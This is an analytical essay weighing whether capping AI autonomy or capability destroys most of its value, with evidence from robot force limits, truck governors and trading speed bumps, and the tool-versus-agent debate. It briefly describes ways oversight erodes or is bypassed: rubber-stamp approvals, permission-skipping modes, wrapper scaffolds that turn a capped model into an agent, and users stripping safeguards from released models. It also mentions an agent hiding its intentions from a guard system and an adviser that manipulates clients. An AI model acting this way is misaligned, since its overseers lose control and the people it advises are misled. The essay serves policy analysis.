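# Does capping a machine's capability destroy most of its value? Evidence from robots, trucks and trading, and what it suggests for AI

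## What a capability cap is and how its cost is measured

A capability cap is a limit built into a machine, or into the setting where it works, that stops it from doing something it could otherwise do. Engineers, regulators and exchanges impose caps when the full capability would endanger people or give some users an unfair advantage. Critics of proposals to cap AI systems object that a capped system would lose most of its value, while others reply that a cap in the right place would remove little of that value. Other industries have used caps long enough to provide some figures on how much value is lost.

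Factories where people work beside robot arms may use power and force limiting, which means running a robot slowly or gently enough that contact with a person stays below set force and pressure limits. The main alternative, speed and separation monitoring, lets the robot run fast while people are far away and slows or stops it as they approach. Many trucks have a speed limiter, also called a governor, which keeps the engine from driving the truck above a set speed. Some financial exchanges impose a speed bump, a short delay on incoming orders, to reduce the fastest traders' advantage. The counterpart in AI is tool AI, whose autonomy, generality or ability is limited so that it remains an aid that people direct. Agent AI takes many actions in pursuit of a goal without a person directing each one.

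### Caps, rules, weaker products and pauses

A speed limiter is a capability cap, whereas a speed limit on a road sign is a rule of conduct that a driver can break by pressing the pedal. The *Hierarchy of Controls* from NIOSH, the US research institute for occupational safety, makes much the same distinction. It ranks engineering controls, which change the equipment or the workspace, above administrative controls, which change how people work, because engineering controls need little human action to be effective. By its criteria, the best engineering controls come with the original equipment, prevent users from interfering with them and do not make the work more difficult, though the last condition is hard for a cap on speed or force to meet.

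A limit is a cap if the person at the machine cannot exceed it at will, whatever quantity it limits. Speed reductions, for example, can fall into different categories of hazard control. NIOSH lists "adjusting line speeds" under administrative controls, while OSHA's *Identifying Hazard Control Options* (2025), a guide from the US workplace-safety regulator, lists switching to a process with less force or speed alongside switching to a less hazardous material.

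A capped product has a capability that it is prevented from fully using, while a weaker product, such as a van with a small engine, never had that capability. Some products are hard to classify. In 1990 IBM introduced a cheaper laser printer that ran at half the speed of its existing model. *PC Magazine* discovered that the two machines were identical except for a few extra chips that slowed the cheaper one down, as the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017) recounts. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) describes this as a way to charge different customers different prices, and finds that it can leave some people better off and nobody worse off. The slower printer was physically capped, but economically it was a weaker product because anyone who wanted the speed could pay for the other model. The caps considered here serve safety, fuel economy or fairness, and a user cannot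 simply buy a way out of them.

A pause stops development or use for a time, so it delays the benefits. A cap lets the machine keep working below a limit, and the loss recurs every year until someone lifts the cap. A cap that a government plans to raise later is similar to a pause, so its yearly loss does not show how large the loss would be under a permanent cap.

### Tool AI and agent AI

Lassiter and Bent (2026) found in *Defining AI Agents* that the word "agent" still lacks a standard definition. They note that OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. A program that books flights by following a fixed script might meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

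It is more useful to ask how autonomous, general and intelligent a system is, as the physicist Anthony Aguirre does in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. The essay's *Executive summary* defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as breadth of scope and adaptability, and intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks, which corresponds to ability in the definition above. Tool AI is any system that is not high in all three. An auction bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor very able; a small language model is general but neither autonomous nor very able; AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is very able but narrow and easy to control. Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful and riskier. Aguirre concedes that pushing hard on any one property tends to raise the others, and that a very general and able system may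 be hard to keep from becoming autonomous, which could make it difficult to cap autonomy alone. His proposals include hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, which would limit its power and speed.

Developers have some freedom to set autonomy separately from capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, treats autonomy as a design decision, so a system that performs well on benchmarks still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The essay grades autonomy by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Required consultation is a cap if the software enforces it, but a rule of conduct if a company merely tells its staff to check the output.

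A cap can also sit outside the AI model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade agents by autonomy, generality, the complexity of the goals they can pursue, and efficacy, meaning their power to affect their surroundings. Efficacy depends heavily on the tools and environment that people give a system, so the same model can be close to harmless in one setting and consequential in another. They contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars. Cutting off the second adviser's access to the market makes it much like the first without changing the model. On their six-step scale of autonomy, tool AI plausibly ends around the third step, where the system carries out a range of tasks but a person must stay engaged and ready to take over.

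Economic models need a cruder distinction. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) defines a "Tool World" as one in which AI is "never allowed (or never able)" to replace human workers fully. This definition does not separate a cap from a weaker product.

### Whose loss, and before or after the benefits

A cap causes its users a loss only if it binds, meaning that it is set below the level they would otherwise choose. A limiter set at 110 kilometers an hour does not affect a driver who never exceeds 90. The same limiter can bind on one fleet but not another, so the loss across an industry depends on how many users want to exceed the cap and by how much.

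Where a cap does bind, the gross loss is the value of the output given up because of it, before counting any benefits. The net loss is the gross loss minus the value of what the cap saves or makes possible, such as fewer accidents, lower fuel use, or a robot working where a fence used to stand. The net loss is negative when those benefits exceed the gross loss. The US environmental regulator, EPA (2024), notes in its guidelines for economic analysis that analysts have counted fuel savings both as a negative cost and as a private benefit, and that the choice is somewhat immaterial if the analysis is consistent. That is true for net loss, but the claim that a cap destroys most of a system's value is usually about gross loss, which an analyst would understate by deducting fuel savings.

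Private value is what a capability is worth to its owner, and social value is what it is worth to everyone together. The EPA similarly distinguishes compliance cost, which falls on the regulated firm, from social cost, which is the sum of all opportunity costs, including the value of goods and services that are no longer produced. It also warns against counting transfers as costs. If a capped truck loses a delivery to a railroad, the truck's owner loses the whole fee, but society loses only the difference in cost and quality between shipping by truck and by rail.

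The gap between private and social value is widest when the value is positional, meaning that it comes only from being ahead of rivals and vanishes if a cap slows everyone equally. Robert Frank's *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005) illustrates a milder form. Most people choose a 3,000-square-foot house among neighbors with 2,000 over a 4,000-square-foot house among neighbors with 6,000. But most also choose four weeks of vacation when others get six over two weeks when others get one. Housing is therefore the more positional good, although Frank does not suggest that people are indifferent to the absolute size of their homes. He compares spending on such goods to an arms race, in which each country's new weapons cancel the other's and both have less left for everything else.

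Information can be an extreme case of the gap between private and social value, as Jack Hirshleifer argued in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). A trader who learns the future before anyone else can get rich. But in a passage reproduced in the blog post *social value of homo economicus* (2009), Hirshleifer asks how much a whole community should pay to learn it simultaneously, and answers "NONE." The post objects that this defies common sense, and the result does depend on the strong assumption that people can only trade what they already have. News that let farmers plant a different crop would be worth paying for. Where the assumption roughly holds, though, a cap can remove nearly all of a machine's value to its owner at almost no cost to society.

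Users look for workarounds to recover the capped performance. They may lawfully redesign the task, for instance by shortening the path a slow robot arm has to travel. They may move to an uncapped substitute or place, such as another type of vehicle or another exchange. Or they may disable the cap. Redesign recovers output and can preserve the safety benefit, so an estimate that assumes the task stays the same will overstate the loss. Moving elsewhere reduces the user's loss but may also remove the safety benefit. Disabling the cap eliminates both the loss and the safety benefit for the user who cheats, while competitors who comply still bear the loss.

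### The share of value lost

Let V(c) be the value that a system yields at its full capability c, and V(k) the value it yields under a cap k. Then

share lost = 1 − V(k)/V(c).

A cap destroys most of the value when V(k) is less than half of V(c). The same ratio matters to a manufacturer deciding whether to slow down some of its products. McAfee (2007) showed in *Pricing Damaged Goods* that whether this is profitable depends on the value of the damaged product relative to the undamaged one, not on how valuations vary among customers.

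Leunig explains that economists' standard measure of welfare, which they use to value new technologies, is consumer surplus, the amount users would have paid for something beyond what they did pay. Where nobody has measured that, output per hour or profit has to serve as a proxy, and profit is a poor one if much of the value is positional.

The percentage loss also depends on whether it is measured against the system's whole output or only against what the system adds over the next best option. Suppose a machine yields 100 units at full capability and 88 under a cap, and the next best option is an older machine that yields 80. The cap removes 12 units, which is 12 percent of the whole output but 60 percent of the 20 units the new machine adds. It is therefore accurate to say either that the cap removes about an eighth of the value or that it destroys most of it. The loss cannot exceed 20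 units as long as users can return to the older machine, because they would switch back if the cap pushed the yield below 80.

Economic historians have disagreed about how much railroads added to the American economy. Robert Fogel asked how Americans would have moved goods if they had dug more canals instead. According to Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?*, he concluded that by 1890 the railroad had raised output per head by only a few percent. *Railroad Redux* (2001), published by the Minneapolis Fed, reports that economists at the bank later reworked the question and found that the contribution may have been much greater. Nobody observed the next best option, so reasonable people can describe it very differently.

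Even with the denominator fixed, a cap on one quantity rarely cuts value in the same proportion. For example, a robot might spend 3 seconds of a 10-second work cycle moving and 7 gripping, waiting or holding a part in place. A cap that halves its speed lengthens movement to 6 seconds and the cycle to 13, so output falls to 10/13 of its former rate, a loss of 23 percent. Output would fall by 50 percent only if the robot did nothing but move. In general, if movement takes up a share m of the cycle and the cap leaves a fraction s of the original speed, the share of output lost is 1 − 1/(1 − m + m/s).

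| Movement in a 10-second cycle | Output lost at half speed | Output lost at quarter speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 9% | 23% |
| 3 seconds | 23% | 47% |
| 6 seconds | 38% | 64% |
| 9 seconds | 47% | 73% |

By this arithmetic, halving the speed can never destroy most of the output. Cutting it to a quarter can, but only if movement takes up more than a third of the cycle. The loss depends on how much of the value comes from the capped quantity, so the severity of the cap alone is a poor guide to it.

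Time is an imperfect measure of value. If the next station on the line needs 14 seconds for each part, slowing the robot's cycle from 10 seconds to 13 doesn't reduce output, because the robot was already waiting for that station. But if the job requires more force than the cap allows, such as pressing a tight bearing into its housing, output drops to zero, even if the pressing took only half a second.

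## The case that a cap gives up most of the value

People who think a cap would give up most of AI's value argue that the loss grows as AI systems keep improving. A capped robot arm, by contrast, loses the same share of its output every year if neither the arm nor the task changes. They say that a system free to act becomes more capable than one that can only answer, and that a person who must approve or carry out each step soon becomes the slowest part of the work. Most of them also predict that a cap would not last because buyers will prefer uncapped systems.

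### Karnofsky's proposal and the first replies

The debate over tool AI grew out of a post by Karnofsky (2012), *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. In it Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend donating to the institute, which worked on risks from superhuman AI. One of his objections was that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent. He thought it could instead be a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. A tool, as he described it, calculates which action A would maximize some quantity P, given a data set D, and then summarizes the calculation for the user, whereas an agent makes the same calculation and then executes A. Since programmers can separate calculating from acting in nearly all modern software, he expected that they could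 do so in a very general AI, which he thought would be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" as a tool.

On this description, tool mode is a very pure capability cap. The tool and the agent run the same computation, so the only value lost comes from having a person read the summary and act on it.

Karnofsky anticipated several objections. He said a tool that needed more data could list what to collect and why. If people wanted it to improve itself, they could run the process for a set number of rounds and get a new tool at the end. He also expected the objection that people racing for power would build agents anyway. His remedy was security measures to stop them, and he did not argue that tools would win the race.

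Critics soon disputed the idea that software naturally gives advice rather than acts. A computer reallocates memory without its owner's approval, and a trading program that waited for a person's approval would lose to programs that trade in microseconds. Programmers require human input only where it is worth the delay. Critics also doubted that users could check a strong tool's advice. A chess program, for example, may choose a move by searching through billions of positions. A user who has to accept advice without checking it adds delay but little safety.

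A short post, *Tools want to become agents*, added that a tool asked for the best plan within its owner's resources will tend to recommend using the AI itself, since it is the most effective resource the owner has. This doesn't show that the cap must fail, because the owner can refuse such plans or rule them out from the start. But it suggests that the owner may be the one who lifts the cap, by following good advice from the tool.

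### Does acting make a system more able?

The essayist Gwern Branwen made a much fuller case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, written in about 2016. The essay's argument about ability begins with a short proof. An agent can always choose only to communicate, which makes it a tool. The best agent therefore has every option the best tool has, plus others, so its best choice cannot be worse. In the notation used for the share of value lost, V(k) ≤ V(c). Gwern adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting does not help, and must look far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. Even if both conditions hold, the proof shows only that a cap cannot add value, and the loss could be zero.

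The case for a large loss depends on the mechanisms Gwern describes next. While computing an answer, a neural network can select which parts of the input to focus on and how long to work on a hard part. During training, it can select what to learn from. A classifier that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat learns little from another dog photo, so it learns faster if it can select more cat photos.

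In simple cases, a system that chooses its own data needs far fewer labels. Suppose it has to find the point on a line where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes". If it receives labels for random points, the number it needs to get within an error of ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε. If it picks each point itself, halving the remaining interval every time, it needs about log₂(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, that is about ten labels instead of roughly a thousand.

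Choice matters even more where success is rare. Random movements of a robot arm would almost never grip an object, so a system that only studied a record of them would have almost no successes to learn from. A system that tries its best guess, sees the result and tries again can learn to grip. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, which made it about as good as a professional, and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern also argues that experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a model trained only on their records has gaps in the situations they never reach. Such a tool may be less safe outside routine use than it looks.

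Gwern concedes that these methods are harder to build and can need much more computation in training. A more serious problem for the case against caps is that most of the choices in the essay involve no action in the outside world. A developer could let a network pick its own training examples and play millions of games against itself, and still allow it only to display answers. Aguirre, for example, counts AlphaGo as tool AI. A cap on outside action gives up only the learning that requires contact with real people, markets or machines. Some critics of Gwern reply that large language models learn mostly by predicting fixed text, which would make that part small. It could still grow if future progress depends on long trial and error in real workplaces.

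Gains in ability also need not add value for society. Gwern cites YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that considered the later effects of its recommendations. The lead researcher called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, but that was by the company's own measures. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats social media recommendations as a case where market forces arguably failed to align revenue with public benefit. If so, private value rose by more than social value, which may even have fallen.

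The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) raises a different concern, that more automation can yield less value in medicine. When a radiologist disagrees with CheXpert, an AI system that assesses medical images, she can only accept its answer or keep her own. A system designed for collaboration might help the two reach a diagnosis that neither had considered. The argument is plausible, but developers had not yet built the collaborative system it compares with CheXpert.

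### What a person in the loop costs

Gwern's economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. As one part of a process gets faster, the other parts take up a growing share of the total time, so speeding up that part further helps less and less. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading decision. However fast the software gets, the firm can at most double its speed while that person remains involved.

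The rule can be turned into an estimate of the share of output lost. Let the person take up a fraction h of the time for a task, and let the machine's part then become s times faster. The task takes h + (1 − h)/s of its original time with the person and (1 − h)/s without. If output depends only on speed, then

share lost by keeping the person = h / (h + (1 − h)/s).

| Person's share of the time at the start | Loss at the start | Loss when the machine is 10 times faster | Loss when it is 100 times faster |
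|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 91% | 99% |

A requirement that reduces output by a tenth today would therefore reduce it by more than half once the machine is ten times faster. A cap that seems to give up little value now could later destroy most of it, even if no one tightens the cap.

The formula assumes that every task waits for the person. If she checks only one task in twenty, the loss is far smaller. The formula also assumes that nothing else delays the work, but a faster drug-design program still has to wait for clinical trials, so Amdahl's law also limits the gain from removing the person. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that human slowness is irrelevant in most areas, and that where a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts and leave people in control of the whole.

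Gwern's argument also covers human mistakes. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among moves the program suggested. By Gwern's account, human errors, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games from about 2007, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. A person who still approves each move under those conditions subtracts value even if speed doesn't matter.

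Some evidence from outside chess supports this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that people who supervise automated systems become less vigilant and lose the skills they need to step in. Users of AI agents face so many requests for approval that they stop reading them closely. The paper concludes that developers should design for better oversight, with deliberate points of friction, and that employers should train supervisors and rotate them. These measures might well make the supervisor useful again and so answer the worry about errors, but they would also make her slower and more expensive, which adds to the cost in Gwern's formula.

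*AI as Normal Technology* disputes Gwern's conclusion but accepts his premise for the strictest caps. It concedes that if a person must approve every action, the benefits of automation usually shrink so much that the approval becomes a rubber stamp or the system is "outcompeted by a less safe solution". It favors audits, monitoring and automatic circuit breakers, which let the machine run until something looks wrong.

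### Why holders of this view expect caps to fail

If the cost of keeping a person in the loop grows, so does the incentive to remove that person. Gwern concedes that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some areas, "but the pressure will always be there". Developers can respond by selling a version that asks for approval less often, and users can change the settings. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) mentions that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode called "dangerously-skip-permissions".

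A cap can also lose its effect without anyone removing it. Gwern points to signs that operational pressure was leading US military drone operators to approve actions without scrutiny. Gwern also cites Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a safe tool. Many drivers follow its directions without thinking, so through them the software changes traffic across a city, and Google then collects data on the result.

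The industrial version of the argument is simpler. A factory buys a robot for the parts it makes, and a freight company buys a truck for the loads it delivers. Suppose two robot arms have the same price and working life, but one is capped at two parts a minute and the other makes three. The uncapped arm's purchase price per part is a third lower, so a manufacturer with thin margins will choose it. That advantage shrinks if the faster arm needs a fence, more floor space or more expensive insurance.

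*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) applies this reasoning to labor in general. A better vacuum still needs a cleaner in every room, while a thousand robots that work alone can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Sytsma uses a growth model to try to measure that difference for a whole economy. Barnett and his coauthors call the choice between tools and agents a false one, because agents will offer benefits that tools cannot. Their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs, so they have a stake in the prediction.

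*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) restates Gwern's argument and says that "selection pressures" favor systems that pursue outcomes over systems that execute instructions. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, adds that AI companies are trying to build agents because customers want them and investors are excited about them. It also returns to the argument about ability, claiming that training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, even if its engineers want a docile tool.

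Investors have begun to make a similar argument. Sanjot Malhi, a partner at the venture capital firm Northzone, writes in *AI productivity tools are overhyped and overfunded. Investors should look elsewhere* (2026) that a tool that needs human supervision "simply cannot compete" with a product that does months of work in a weekend. His main evidence is software development, where GitHub's Copilot came first, followed by agents that worked for hours and then by systems that work for weeks. Northzone has invested in such systems, so his account is better evidence of what funders are looking for than of what the products achieve.

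Stein provides more systematic evidence. He classified 177,436 publicly available tools for AI agents and estimated their use from download counts. Tools that let an agent change something, for instance by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27 percent of use in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. The rest only read or analyzed information. However, software development accounted for about 90 percent of downloads, and Stein could not observe whether anyone ran a tool after downloading it. In February 2026, Ars Technica's *AI companies want you to stop chatting with bots* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had released products for managing teams of agents, but that agents still needed heavy human correction.

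None of this selection evidence shows how much value a cap destroys. In a competitive market, a product that is five percent better can displace its rivals, so tools would tend to turn into agents even if a cap removed very little of their value. Gwern's most vivid cases, trading, drones and chess, are also all contests, where much of the value of speed comes from being faster than the opponent. The same may be true of rivalry between AI developers.

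Selection also depends on what buyers are allowed to buy and who pays for accidents. Barnett and colleagues reply that societies can restrain a technology that has substitutes, such as nuclear power, but not one that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, objects that this theory is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people held back lacked decisive advantages. He notes that subsidies sustained renewable energy until it could compete with fossil fuels, and thinks AI tools that assist people could follow the same path. Drago, who co-founded a company that builds such tools, admits that they may not stay competitive on every task.

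*AI as Normal Technology* puts more weight on regulation and liability. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore much of the cost. This ended when regulation made the companies bear it. The essay finds the same pattern in self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo came out ahead and the more aggressive Cruise fell behind after regulators revoked its license. This is good evidence that law can change which products win. But Waymo's cars drive themselves, so the winner was a safer agent, not a tool. The essay also leaves out military AI, so it doesn't answer Gwern's drone example.

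## The case that a well-placed cap costs little

Some researchers who want to cap AI expect to keep most of what people want from it. They think a system's danger comes from a particular feature or combination of features that most useful work doesn't need. They would cap only that, and in some proposals the system's intelligence is left uncapped. They also think people will trust a limited system with jobs they would never give an unlimited one, so a cap could create some value.

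### What the proposals would cap

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the most dangerous systems would combine high autonomy, generality and ability. That combination makes people so effective that a system with it could replace them entirely. He would bar full AGI (artificial general intelligence), which could do essentially all human cognitive tasks on its own, at or above the level of top experts. He would also bar superintelligence, which would outperform even large groups of experts.

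He would still allow a general and very able system that mostly answers questions, a self-driving car that is autonomous but narrow, and a personal assistant that is general and autonomous but of limited ability. Developers could combine several systems into a more powerful one if people could monitor how the parts worked together. A developer could choose whether to give up autonomy, generality or high ability, and would presumably pick the one that mattered least to the product.

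The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues analyze the danger in much the same way in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025). They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, which are the means of acting on the world, and argue that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. They propose a "Scientist AI" with no goals and very few affordances, but no cap on its intelligence. They expect it to become safer with more computing power, because its answers would come closer to the correct probabilities.

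Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would propose theories to explain the data, favoring short ones that fit well. Each extra bit needed to state a theory would halve its initial weight. An inference machine would then answer questions by averaging the theories' predictions according to their weights. If two equally good theories put the chance that a drug is harmful at 40 percent and at zero, it would report 20 percent, whereas an ordinary neural network might settle on one theory and be overconfident. It would also keep no memory of earlier questions, so it could not carry a plan from one question to the next.

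The engineer Eric Drexler would accept superhuman ability and, in a sense, full generality. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that each perform a bounded task and together can do anything people ask, including developing new services. A translation service could draw on superhuman knowledge of history and chemistry but would only translate text. His model doesn't need a single agent that pursues open-ended goals and rewrites itself.

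Researchers at the AI company Hugging Face distinguish five levels of autonomy in AI agents and argue that only the highest, full autonomy, should not be developed (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*).

| Level | What the AI model controls |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs |
| Router | Which of the developer's paths the program follows |
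| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run |

Up to the fourth level, developers control the code that the agent can use, so they can, for example, stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code could cause security breaches that no developer foresaw.

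How much value this cap would destroy depends on its wording. Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", and a cap that used this definition would permit a coding agent confined to a sealed-off computer. But their example of the fifth level is a program that writes code at a user's request and runs it. Banning such programs would rule out ordinary coding agents, and software development dominated the downloads in Stein's study of agent tools.

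### Why most of the value might survive

*Keep the Future Human* argues that "we may lose surprisingly little" if the world stops short of AGI. People have barely begun to use the systems they already have. Many of the most capable systems, such as those that recognize speech or make scientific predictions, are narrow anyway. The world already has physicists and medical researchers, who could achieve far more with better tools.

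Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost". He replies that if humanity waits until it can build AGI safely, almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits, while rushing could end in catastrophe for everyone. Even if waiting is better on balance, the loss from delay could still be large, and people who die before a delayed cure arrives never benefit from it.

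How much value a cap destroys also depends on when it takes effect. In March 2025, Aguirre judged that AI tools were probably manageable if they stayed comparable to the best systems of the time. A cap at that level would have taken away little that people were using then. Developers have since released much more capable systems, so the same cap would now stop AI from doing work that people rely on.

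Drexler starts from what customers want, such as a spacecraft design or a proof of a theorem. No single job requires every ability, and a system that can develop new services can meet new demands as they arise. He concludes that AGI agents "offer no compelling value". Separate services also let engineers test each component by itself and have rival systems check one another's proposals for flaws.

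Drexler also answers Gwern's worry that people will slow the machines down. He argues that people cause delay when they take part in every step, but not when they set the goals and monitor the results from outside, so AI systems could improve algorithms at full speed under human guidance. Major strategic decisions usually leave time to think, and an AI that could make an excellent decision could instead suggest excellent options. Drexler accepts that speed will favor direct AI control in missile guidance and financial trading. Monitoring from outside avoids delay, but it may also be weaker oversight, because someone who never holds up the work may notice a problem too late to prevent it.

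Bengio and colleagues argue that scientific research doesn't need AI agents. Scientist AI, the non-agentic system they propose, would estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce the uncertainty between competing theories. People would run the most informative experiments and add the results to its data. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that agency "would be required to perform many of the tasks that humans execute", so a good deal of work outside research would be left to people or other systems. Scientist AI was also only a research plan. Researchers had tried the underlying methods on small theories in particular fields, but nobody had shown that these methods would work at the scale of the largest models.

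The rise of large language models tested Drexler's picture. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that his report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, and gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler revisits the report after four years and admits that he had expected specialized systems and that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought. But he points out that a general model is easy to adapt to a narrow role, and he still knows of "no persuasive argument" that a single powerful agent would be more valuable.

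Many people might pay a great deal for an agent that makes them money with little supervision. AI services could do all of an economy's productive work without offering that. If such an agent made its money by capturing existing wealth, it would be very valuable to its owner but have little or negative value to society. Drexler's claim may therefore hold for society as a whole but poorly predict what people will build. He seems to have expected this, since he thought AGI would probably arrive unless someone actively prevented it.

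Mitchell and colleagues compared benefits and risks more systematically. They collected statements about AI agents from research, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and sorted them by the value at stake, such as privacy or efficiency. Risks to safety, privacy and security grew with autonomy, but so did some benefits. They conclude that full autonomy has "no clear benefit", which is hard to reconcile with their own judgment that each level offers more assistance than the one before. A survey of statements also can't measure how much the final step to full autonomy adds. Supporters of fully autonomous AGI say it could help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should always keep some control, but this doesn't settle how much of that help a controlled system could give.

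The paper's best example of the value of human control is a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. Until such checks are needed, they only reduce measured output per hour.

A simple formula helps to locate the disagreement about gross loss. Let q be the share of a system's value that comes from work requiring the capped feature, and r the fraction of that value that people and permitted systems can still deliver. Then

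share lost = q(1 − r).

| Share of value that needs the capped feature | Loss if 90% is recoverable | Loss if 50% is recoverable | Loss if 10% is recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| 60% | 6% | 30% | 54% |
| 90% | 9% | 45% | 81% |

A cap destroys most of the value only if more than half of the value depends on the capped feature and less than half of that can be recovered. Aguirre and Drexler expect people with good tools to recover most of it. Gwern's argument implies that they will recover less as machines get faster and people slow them down more. The proposals give plausible reasons for optimism, but they don't measure how much value depends on the capped feature or how much of that people can recover.

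### How a cap could open new uses

Gwern's proof that a capped system cannot beat an uncapped one compares the best that each can do. But the uncapped system may be too risky to use. Suppose an unlimited agent would earn a hospital $1,000 a day but had a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of making a $2 million mistake. The expected damage would be $2,000 a day, so the hospital would not use it. If a limited version earned $600 a day and had a 1 in 100,000 chance of the same mistake, its expected damage would be $20 a day. The cap would then raise the technology's value to the hospital from nothing to $580 a day. Similarly, a force-limited robot might work beside people where a faster arm would need a fence.

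Mitchell and colleagues note that an AI agent with access to a bank account could buy things for its owner but could also drain the account. They also note that companies had so far held back from releasing agents that make purchases on their own. A company might be willing to sell such an agent if the bank enforced a low spending limit.

The most ambitious new use is as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm under any plausible reading of the safety rules, and block it if the risk was too high. People would have reason to trust these estimates because Scientist AI would have no goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues think this guardrail could let people deploy agents that would otherwise be unsafe.

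A clever agent might still hide its intentions or find a loophole. According to the paper, the guard must therefore be at least as capable as the agent and should reject requests that rest on contradictory or very improbable assumptions, but more research is needed to find out whether this would guarantee safety. A company would also have to pay for two powerful systems. The guard is valuable in this role only if someone is running agents, so its value doesn't show that a world without agents would lose little.

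A cap can open new uses only if buyers have good reason to believe it works. *Keep the Future Human* asks developers to estimate the probability of failure and justify the estimate, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. One approach is to prove mathematically that a program has some property, such as that a person can always shut it down. In 2025 Aguirre thought this was feasible for short programs and simple properties, and hoped that AI would extend it to much more complex ones.

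The law could also make capped systems more attractive to sell. Aguirre would make developers of systems high in all three properties strictly liable, so they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would normally pay only if they were at fault. This would weaken the argument that buyers will always choose the uncapped machine, because its price would have to cover the harm it does to others. No company could pay for the catastrophes that worry Aguirre most, so he would also make individuals criminally liable in some cases and let judges halt dangerous projects.

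### Can simple software turn a tool into an agent?

A short program can turn an AI model that only answers questions into an agent. The program asks the model what someone pursuing a certain goal should do next, carries out the answer, adds the result to the next question and repeats. Programmers call such a program scaffolding or a wrapper. Aguirre acknowledges that wrappers can do this. He gave a 90 percent chance that AI would reach human-level agency by combining existing methods with other known techniques.

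Bengio and colleagues raise the same objection to their own proposal. Scientist AI's lack of memory would not prevent the conversion, because the wrapper could store the results and supply them with each question. They suggest that a second copy of the system should judge whether a question or answer is too risky and, if so, withhold the answer. They also call for tight security and for laws against misuse, and say that technical measures alone will not be enough.

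These defenses work only if someone other than the user controls the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can check every question and refuse some. But *Keep the Future Human* warns that if a company releases a powerful model for anyone to modify, users can probably remove its built-in safeguards, and it calls for strong restrictions on such releases. When a model runs on a user's own computer, a ban on wrappers relies on the user to follow it.

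However, disabling the cap with a wrapper may not recover all of the lost value. If Gwern is right that training systems to act makes them more capable, a wrapped tool would still perform worse than a purpose-built agent.

A tool can also influence the world through the people who follow its advice. Suppose a client follows a plan with probability p, and the plan produces a result worth u if followed and nothing otherwise. An adviser trained to maximize p × u can improve its score by exaggerating the plan's merits to raise p. Drexler would train it to maximize u alone, so it would gain nothing by manipulating the client. He concedes that competition may still favor advisers that tell people what they want to hear. For forecasts that could affect their own outcome, such as election predictions, Bengio and colleagues propose a similar remedy, which is to ask the system what would happen if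 nobody saw its answer.

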